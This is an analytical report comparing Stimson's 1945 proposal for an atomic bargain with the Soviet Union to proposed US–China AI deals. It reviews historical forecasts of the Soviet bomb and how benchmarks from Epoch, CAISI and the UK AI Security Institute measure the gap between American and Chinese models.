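# Does a narrow US–China gap in AI undermine the comparison with 1945?

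## What was proposed in 1945, and why does it assume a leader?

In September 1945 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and Henry Stimson, its Secretary of War, urged President Harry Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly about controlling it. Truman never fully committed to the idea, and four years later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since returned to this episode because they expect AI to matter as much to military power as the bomb did, and they see the United States and China racing to build it. Some want the country in front to make a *leader's offer*, in which the side that is ahead in a technology proposes to share it or hold back in return for joint control.

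In 1945, only the United States had the atomic bomb. Its lead in AI is much smaller, which weakens the comparison. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, and the gap keeps changing, so either country could plausibly be ahead within a year or two. This report calls that condition near-parity.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its maker adjusts by training the program on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. *International Security*, a policy paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers to systems capable of "broad, complex cognitive labor". Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run a model. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. The maker of an open-weight model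 publishes the weights, so anyone may download and run them, and the maker cannot take them back.

### Stimson's terms

Stimson reached his proposal in stages. In June 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he and Truman thought they might later win concessions from Russia in return for technical information. At the Potsdam conference, he asked Truman whether the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state. By 11 September, five weeks after Hiroshima, he had given up on making Soviet reform a condition. In the letter accompanying his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he explained that Moscow would resent a demand for internal change, making an agreement less likely. He also expected reform to come slowly and did not want to wait for it.

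Stimson proposed that the United States go directly to Moscow after talks with Britain, which was already in effect a partner in the bomb. The United States would stop improving and manufacturing the bomb as a weapon if the Russians and the British agreed to do the same. It would impound the bombs it already had if each of the three governments promised not to use one in war without the consent of the other two. Stimson also suggested a covenant to exchange future commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy. France and China could join afterwards, and the United Nations after them.

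Stimson cared even more about how the proposal was made than about its terms. It had to come from the United States, with British backing, because he thought the Soviets would not take it seriously if it came from a conference full of small nations that had not shown their power in the war.

The memorandum has no provision for inspection and does not settle who would guard the impounded bombs. The halt was also less even-handed than it sounds. If everyone had stopped work in the autumn of 1945, the Americans would have kept their factories and their experience of building a working bomb, while the Soviet Union would have had neither. Washington would therefore have given up less than the offer's critics feared, and Moscow had an obvious reason to hesitate.

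Stimson based his argument on how short the American lead would be. He expected Russia to have the bomb in four to twenty years, and he thought the exact date mattered much less than whether the Russians were willing partners by then. Approaching them early meant gambling on their good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. But he thought it was riskier to keep negotiating about everything else with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip," because that would feed their suspicion and spur them to an all-out effort to build their own.

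### The quarrel in Washington

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, wanted nearly the opposite. He was about to leave for a conference of foreign ministers in London, and he thought the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. According to Stimson's diary, quoted in the US Energy Department's online history of these months, Byrnes meant to have "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record that on 10 October he told his colleagues he had begged Stimson not to recommend international consultation to Truman. He also said that the government did not yet know enough about atomic energy to discuss cooperation, and that it should first find out whether it could "work out a decent peace".

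Both men treated the monopoly as leverage. Stimson wrote that American authorship of the bomb was "a most potent lever" for getting his proposals accepted. They disagreed about what that leverage could achieve and how long it would last. Byrnes tried his approach first, at the London conference. At one tense moment Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference ended with little progress. By December Byrnes had come to favor a cooperative plan because he had seen that the bomb was not helping him with the Soviets, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. One failed conference is weak evidence against using a lead as a threat, and Stimson's alternative was never tried.

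Stimson put the proposal to the cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office. The Energy Department's historians call the cabinet "unenthusiastic". But the notes of the meeting, in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), record seven people as agreeing with Stimson, though one of them wanted no decision for six months. Three were against. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, asked whether the United States would give everything and receive nothing, and Tom Clark, the Attorney General, wanted to go on carrying a big stick. The notes are terse, so "agreed with Stimson" could mean support for a direct approach to Moscow or only for scientific exchange.

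The ambiguity matters because the discussion had drifted from Stimson's proposal, which was an approach to a rival, to a cabinet argument about whether to give away a secret. Truman had to point out that they were considering exchanging only scientific knowledge and would keep the industrial knowledge back. The press lost this distinction. A dispatch of 22 September, which the N.Z. Press Association carried under the title *Atomic Bomb Secret*, described a proposal by Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. The idea was unpopular in that form. Polls in late September, which OSTI's history cites, found that some 70 percent of the public and more than 90 percent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets.

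Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson, tried to correct the record in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He backed the whole plan and noted that it did not include revealing how to make the weapon. His main argument was that American control was temporary whatever Truman decided, because the experts had no doubt that Russia could build a bomb without help, and that policy should start from that premise.

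Truman did not take Stimson's advice. His message to Congress on 3 October named Britain and Canada for the first talks and left out the Soviet Union. In November the three governments proposed a United Nations commission, the route Stimson had warned against. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy, violators would face swift punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would have given up little until later. The Soviet Union responded with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, which the United States could not accept. The commission voted ten to none for the American plan that December,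 but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Four premises

Stimson did not list the conditions under which his offer made sense. They are easy enough to extract from the memorandum, and any later leader's offer needs them too:

1. The leader has something the rival lacks.
2. Both sides know it.
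3. The lead lasts long enough to negotiate.
4. The leader can give or withhold what it has.

Hiroshima took care of the first two. The United States had bombs and the Soviet Union did not, and Stimson could write with confidence that Soviet leaders had noticed what the new weapon did to the balance of power. (Molotov's remark in London is a reminder that a rival can know about a lead perfectly well and decline to be impressed by it.)

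Stimson's offer makes sense only when the lead is temporary but lasts long enough to bargain with. If the lead would be gone before talks began, the leader would have nothing to offer in exchange for concessions. But a leader who expected to stay ahead permanently would have little reason to offer anything, and Stimson's case rested on his belief that American superiority was "momentary".

It was already doubtful in 1945 how much the leader could give or withhold. The government owned the bombs and the plants, so Truman could have ordered a halt, but he had much less power over whether the Soviets learned to build a bomb. Stimson told the cabinet that "the secret will give itself away", and Abe Fortas, who also attended, expected it to get out soon after industry began to use atomic energy. That left Truman able to offer restraint with his own weapons and a place in a partnership.

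### The offer comes back for AI

Two widely read essays from 2024 applied the idea to AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, set out his version in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, and he wants an alliance of democracies to build it first, with a healthy lead of perhaps two years. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, because each side would rush for fear of the other, and he calls a safety treaty between close rivals "fanciful". In his plan, once it is clear that the United States will decisively win, it promises China and other adversaries that it will not interfere in their affairs and will share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they accept safety norms and a nonproliferation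 regime. He expects them to agree because they will know they cannot win.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He calls it an "entente strategy" and credits it to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research institute. Under this plan, a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, builds AI quickly and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries until it has a clear advantage, even a temporary one. It then uses its military superiority as a threat and offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Its adversaries become increasingly isolated, until they are better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the competition.

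Like Stimson's proposal, these offers come from the side that is ahead, but their timing differs. Stimson wanted to talk because the lead was going to end. Aschenbrenner would wait until the rival has no hope of catching up, and Amodei hopes to turn even a temporary advantage into a durable one. Both count on visible superiority to get the rival to negotiate, which puts them closer to Byrnes than to Stimson, who worried about negotiating with the weapon on display. Amodei's coalition would also require support for spreading democracy, the general kind of political condition that Stimson had decided to drop.

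Their nuclear precedent is also different. Amodei likens the incentive he proposes to "Atoms for Peace", the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner likewise says that the United States offered help with peaceful uses in exchange for nonproliferation, and that no other path has been shown to work. But by 1953 the Soviet Union had had its own bomb for four years. Help with reactors was meant to induce countries without weapons to stay that way, and it did not get the main rival to give up its arsenal. The precedent is therefore a weaker model for a deal with China than either essay suggests.

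Some people who want an agreement do not accept that one side must win first. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, is inspired by the 1946 plan but wants a constituent assembly of many states to write the treaty, because he does not trust the United States and China to define it alone. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) appealed to President Trump's taste for direct, bilateral dealmaking, which is closer to Stimson's method. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues for a verified deal between the two countries to slow down for roughly a decade. Anthropic still holds that democracies should lead, and its *2028 AI Leadership*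 counts a Chinese lead among the greatest threats to a good outcome.

Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about technologies such as AI, are cautious about the nuclear comparison. Several of the differences they list affect whether a leader can give or withhold anything. States built and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies build most AI and would probably advance the science whatever governments did. AI research is also international, largely public and cheaper to enter, while atomic work was a closely guarded secret. They also think nuclear developments are easier to verify from outside. Finally, the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no obvious plateau for AI, so a leader in AI has less reason to feel that it has enough.

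Policymakers in 1945 had just come through a catastrophic war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities. Governments today may have to act on AI before they see it do comparable harm. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in March 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than Washington and Moscow did. That judgment looks optimistic beside Amodei's remark three years later that the world seemed headed for a second cold war.

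They also warn that 1945 is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed how it ended. The failure of international control therefore does not prove that a leader's offer must fail, and the better evidence is how the people involved formed their beliefs and reacted to one another. They think the case is worth studying because influential people inside a state with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up. They list eleven differences, and the size of the lead is not among them.

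## How clear was the American lead in 1945?

In 1945 people could only guess how long the American monopoly on the atomic bomb would last, and those best placed to guess disagreed widely. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project that built the American bomb, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to develop one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists who directed American war research, had told Secretary of War Henry Stimson in the autumn of 1944 that the Soviets could do it in three or four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test.

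### The forecasts

Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected postwar estimates by officials, scientists and journalists of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traced the CIA's. Nearly all of them overestimated the time it would take. Franck, Hughes and five other Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago made the best forecast in June 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb. In *The Franck Report* (1945), they wrote that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

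| When | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | 3–4 years | 1947–48 | Department of Energy |
| Spring 1945 | Groves | 20 years | 1965 | Department of Energy |
| June 1945 | Chicago scientists | 3–4 years after the bomb's first demonstration | 1948–49 | Franck and colleagues |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 6 years | 1951 | Gordin |
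| December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | "perhaps two years" | 1947 | Gordin |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | 1951 | Gordin |
| October 1946 | CIA | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–53 | Steury |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | At least 4 years, perhaps more than 20 | 1952 to after 1970 | Gordin |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 | Steury |

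Gordin found that Groves gave three different ranges in three months of 1945, rather than sticking to twenty years. In September he told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace, and less if they made a major effort. In October he told a House committee five to twenty. In November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty if they worked in complete secrecy, and "more likely the latter". The conditions changed each time, so he never quite contradicted himself. Truman was more confident than any of his experts. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, he thought the Soviets would "never" match the American accomplishment.

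The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate between 1946 and 1949. The agency's first forecast, in 1946, was a range that began only a few months after the actual date, but its later reports put more and more weight on 1953. In a July 1948 report to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible". Its analysts repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. In September, three days before Truman announced that the Soviets had exploded a bomb, they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, as Burr recounts in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

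These forecasts are hard to rank by accuracy. Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years looks accurate if counted from Hiroshima, but they made it almost a year earlier, and counted from then it was too short. Szilard, who helped write the Franck Report, had changed his estimate to six years by October. Gordin also points out that forecasters rarely said what they meant by "having the bomb". It could mean knowing how to build one, running a reactor, carrying out a test, or owning a stockpile and the aircraft to deliver it. A forecaster could therefore say "five years" in 1945 and again in 1947 without noticing that the predicted date had moved.

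The Chicago scientists distinguished between how soon other nations could build a first bomb and how long they would need to draw even with the United States. They thought drawing even would take eight or ten years if the United States kept working intensively.

### Why the long forecasts failed

The longest estimates often came from people with the most secret information. One of Groves's secrets was how much uranium he controlled. He chaired the Combined Development Trust, which the United States and Britain had set up to buy up the world's supply. In a December letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. Gordin describes this as 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but Groves's letter gives a much lower figure for the longer term.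 If low-grade deposits were counted regardless of mining cost, the group's share fell to 35 percent, with the rest in Russia and Argentina.

Four days after giving the Senate his longest estimate, Groves wrote that the Russians could probably not use their ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and Stalin later disregarded those costs.

The CIA made a similar mistake with better evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant near Bitterfeld, Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day and sending it to the Soviet Union. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. Producers could use calcium that pure to separate uranium metal from its ore, and such a quantity had no plausible non-nuclear use. From these shipments, analysts calculated that the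 Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors. But they believed from prewar geological surveys that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for a project of that size, so they concluded that the project was going badly. The Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since 1946 at the latest. In 1948 the CIA decided that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. It raised the number of bombs it expected the Soviets to have by 1955 but did not change its estimate of when they would have the first one.

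The analysts also based an estimate on the pace of the American project. They assumed that the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, and worked out how long the Americans had taken to get from there to a bomb. That gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, which was about four months too late. According to Steury, the method left out information published after the war, espionage, captured German scientists, and the advantage of knowing for certain that a bomb could be made to work. Franck and colleagues had recognized that last advantage in June 1945, when they argued that if an arms race was unavoidable, the United States should put off revealing the bomb so that other countries would have to begin "on the basis of guesswork".

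Estimates of Soviet industry were also wrong. According to Atomic Archive, American industrialists persuaded the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb, that the United States led by three to ten years in production facilities. Industry representatives also told Groves that the Soviets lacked the necessary infrastructure. Groves, who had built the Pentagon, thought engineering was the hard part of making a bomb, while many of his physicists thought it was the physics.

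Gordin concludes that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviet programme most, namely uranium shortages, ruined heavy industry and the needs of civilians, but did not allow for how far Stalin would go to overcome these obstacles. Stalin could deprive the civilian economy of resources without facing unrest, send prospectors across Central Asia and strip factories from the countries his army occupied. After the Soviet test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) likewise attributed the result to the programme's top priority. The physicists' shorter forecasts were more accurate, but partly because many of them had paid less attention to the problems that Stalin overcame by force.

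Rivalries inside the American government made it harder to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The Air Force, which expected to deliver the bombs in any nuclear war, favored an early date. The Navy, which feared that the bomb would make it obsolete, favored a later one. Each service could find evidence for what it already believed.

### How much of a monopoly was it?

The American arsenal was tiny when Stimson made his proposal. The Department of Energy counts two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Fewer were ready to use. In early 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for seven bombs, and none was assembled. The stockpile reached 170 only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

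Very few Americans knew this. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control. He asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", and said that only a few officials knew. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), also from the Federation, reports that the government released official figures for these years in 1993.

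The United States had so few bombs that impounding them, as Stimson proposed, would have been a very small concession. He also proposed a promise to stop making bombs, which would have been a much larger one. The United States would have given up the hundreds of bombs it built over the next five years, and these accounted for most of its advantage.

The monopoly was not entirely American either. Britain and the United States had promised in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 not to use the bomb against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without each other's consent, so Stimson's plan to talk to the British first was more than a courtesy. Franck and colleagues thought British scientists knew as much as the Americans about the basic science, though not about some of the engineering. The agreement limited what Washington could do with its monopoly, but Britain still had no bomb of its own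 and so was not a second nuclear power.

Soviet espionage did more damage. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Truman did not know that Stalin had already learned about the bomb from his spies. Gordin writes that several highly placed Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project obtained significant details of its work. The Lyncean Group notes that, as a result, the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb. Groves knew more about the spying than anyone else making public forecasts, but he does not seem to have considered it in his estimates.

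When Truman's cabinet argued in September 1945 about whether to share the secret of the bomb, the Soviets already had part of it. They still lacked the necessary uranium, reactors and factories, which spies could not supply. The CIA and British intelligence judged that the uranium shortage would cancel out whatever the Soviets had learned from spies and German scientists. The British forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951 on that basis. The shortage did delay the Soviets, but by much less than either agency expected.

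### Four years or twenty

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb thirteen days short of four years after Stimson's memorandum, slightly earlier than the four to twenty years he had allowed. His argument didn't depend on the date, because he cared more about whether the Russians would be willing partners when they got the bomb. His range covered most of the disagreement between Bush and Groves, and his argument held at either end of it.

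That argument applied to any lead that would eventually end, even a short one. Bush had made a similar case to Stimson a year before. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush described telling Stimson that a closely held Anglo-American monopoly might drive Russia to develop its own bomb in secret and lead to a clash "say 20 years from now". A longer monopoly would postpone that danger without removing it. Stimson wanted a bargain that would save civilization "not for five or for twenty years, but forever", and by that standard even a lead as long as Groves estimated was only a delay. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the 1946 government study that preceded the Baruch Plan, also held that the monopoly would "inevitably disappear", though it accepted that international control would probably end it sooner.

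The length of the lead mattered far more to Byrnes's approach. A government can use a monopoly to extract concessions only while the monopoly lasts, so Groves's estimate of twenty years made that policy look much better than Bush's estimate of four. Stimson was also a little too quick to dismiss the question. An agreement was worth having either way, but the length of the lead affected how much Washington should have been willing to concede for one. The United States would have given up much more by stopping early if it had twenty years of monopoly ahead of it than if it had four.

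Even so, the American lead was less uncertain than a lead in AI measured in months. The forecasters were arguing about years, and even Vandenberg's two years, the shortest forecast of the period, would have left time to negotiate. Stimson wrote his memorandum in September 1945, and the United Nations talks had failed by the end of 1946, about fifteen months later. The actual monopoly lasted another thirty-two months. The talks failed for reasons other than lack of time. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted a different offer, and Zaidi and Dafoe lean towards the pessimists, calling the failure of international control "overdetermined".

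Possession of a bomb was also close to a yes-or-no fact, though the Soviets tried to obscure whether they had one. In November 1947, before the first Soviet test, Molotov declared that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Gordin explains that such hints could help to deter an American attack. After the test, the Soviets kept quiet because they did not want to provoke an attack before they had built a stockpile. Neither tactic confused Washington for long. American analysts still treated the first Soviet bomb as a future event after Molotov's speech, and Truman announced the test 25 days after it took place.

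Gordin thinks the forecasters of the 1940s had an easier job than people now trying to predict artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can match humans across most kinds of thinking. They were watching one adversary develop one technology that their own country had already built, and their predictions were still wrong. But everyone in 1945 could agree on who had the bomb. An AI model improves by degrees and may be better than its rivals at some tasks and worse at others, so two governments could disagree about which of them is ahead today.

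## How is the gap between American and Chinese models measured, and how wide is it?

Researchers compare AI models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They express the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models in months or as a percentage of a score, and the two units leave very different impressions even when both figures are correct. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged in May that a new Chinese model was about eight months behind. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, had put the gap at 3 percent.

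### Counting in months

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two gaps that people tend to confuse. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leading side first had a model as good as the trailing side's current best. The forward-looking gap is the time the trailing side will need to match the leader's current best. Anyone with test results and release dates can calculate the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and the pace of research.

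Nearly all the published figures for AI measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the trailing side's current level. The forecasters of the 1940s were all guessing at the forward-looking gap, which is how long the trailing side will take to reach the leader's current level. A government deciding whether to make a leader's offer also needs the forward-looking figure, and the backward-looking one is only a stand-in for it. The two are equal if the trailing side takes as long to make the same progress as the leader did. If the leader has just made an unusually large jump, the trailing side may need longer than the backward-looking figure suggests.

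Even looking backward is complicated, because companies release models weeks or months apart and an American model rarely has exactly the same score as the Chinese one. An analyst can count from the first American model that beat the Chinese score, which gives a shorter gap, or from the last one that fell short of it, which gives a longer one. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, but admits that this hides sudden changes of pace.

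### Epoch's index, with a worked example

The most widely cited estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The index gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

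A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope is how sharply scores rise as models improve, so a benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the scores it has observed. Two models can therefore be compared even if they took different tests, and an easy test that every strong model passes has little effect on the ranking at the top. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them.

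By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Epoch's data for that estimate ran to December 2025, and a few rows are enough to show how the method works:

| Model | Developer | Date | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | 25 March 2025 | 144.0 | 141.8–146.1 |
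| o3 | OpenAI (US) | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | 144.5–148.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 145.1–149.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba (China) | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | none given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 1 December 2025 | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |

Qwen3 came out on 25 July 2025 with a score of 145.3. The first American model to beat that score was o3, which came out on 16 April, so the gap was 100 days. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December with a score of 144.6. o3 was also the first American model to beat that score, so the gap was now 229 days, or about seven and a half months.

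The extra 129 days are the time between the two Chinese releases. On this index, the best Chinese score had barely risen since July. A backward-looking gap grows by one day every day until the trailing side releases a better model, and then it drops. Since testers usually publish their estimates when a major Chinese model appears, they tend to measure the gap near its lowest point.

The confidence intervals make both figures uncertain. Qwen3's 100-day gap in July would shrink to zero if its true score was at the top of its range, 148.4, because the only model in the table that clearly beat that score, GPT-5, came out two weeks later. The gap would grow to at least 122 days if the true score was at the bottom of the range, 141.9, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed in March. DeepSeek-V3.2's 229-day gap would be at least 145 days at the top of its range, counting from Grok 4, and at least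 304 days at the bottom, because OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had reached 141.0 by the end of January. These ranges ignore the uncertainty in the American scores, but they exaggerate the doubt if errors tend to push all the scores in the same direction.

Epoch's minimum of four months is longer than Qwen3's 100 days. Epoch may have counted from the last American model that Qwen3 overtook, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out 122 days before Qwen3. But the minimum could equally come from another pair of models. The gap also depends on which date is used for o3. Epoch lists its release date as 16 April 2025 and its publication date as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it. Counting from the announcement would increase Qwen3's gap from 100 days to 217.

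Epoch refits the index as new results come in, so existing scores change. In a later table, which runs to May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 has risen to 146.5 and overtaken Qwen3, now at 145.8. The two day-counts are unchanged because o3 has also risen, to 147.3, but DeepSeek-V3.2 is now less than a point behind it.

Using that later data, Epoch AI estimated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. The strongest open-weight models in the table are Chinese. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score 153 days earlier. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so an 8-point gap can correspond to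 four months or to more than eight, depending on how fast the best models were improving.

### CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields. It concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI scores models with a method from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and takes the probability of success to be $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)})$. This is close to Epoch's formula, but it applies to single tasks rather than whole benchmarks and gives every task the same slope. Each field counts equally, as does each benchmark within a field. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task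 by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

The raw results look much less uniform than those three numbers:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Breaking into computer systems | 71% | 46% | 32% |
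| PortBench (private) | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
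| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on one of the two science tests. It trailed badly on hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI built. DeepSeek's own technical report used other benchmarks, and on those V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates therefore comes from the choice of tests.

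CAISI's choice has drawn suspicion. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that the centre "likely has its own political agenda". It also contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the American lead widening over time, with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which shows a fairly constant gap. CAISI can reasonably answer the narrower charge that it picked tests to suit the result, because it committed to the whole set in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

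The remaining possibility is that the set of tests favoured American strengths from the start. Each field counted for a fifth of the total, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each, so the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 did worst carried about half the weight. A set with more mathematics and science would have produced a smaller gap, though it would have been an odd choice for a government worried about military power. Outsiders also can't check the private tests, which are kept secret so that they don't end up in training data.

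CAISI's next estimate of the gap was lower, at about six months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, evaluated an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. Overall, the model performed like GPT-5.2, which was released the previous December. On hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, released in February, which puts the gap there at about four months. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. The fall from eight months to six within one spring is some evidence against a steadily widening lead, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

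The two indexes can also differ on how far apart two Chinese models are. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek-V3.1. In Epoch's table, the two models are 6.5 points apart, more than the gap between o3 and GPT-5.

### British tests of hacking ability

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones American, but it leaves out Chinese models whose makers keep the weights private. In July 2026, the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found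 a gap of six to ten months.

The two ends of the new range come from different kinds of tests. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technically minded beginner could usually do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight require a decade or more of experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

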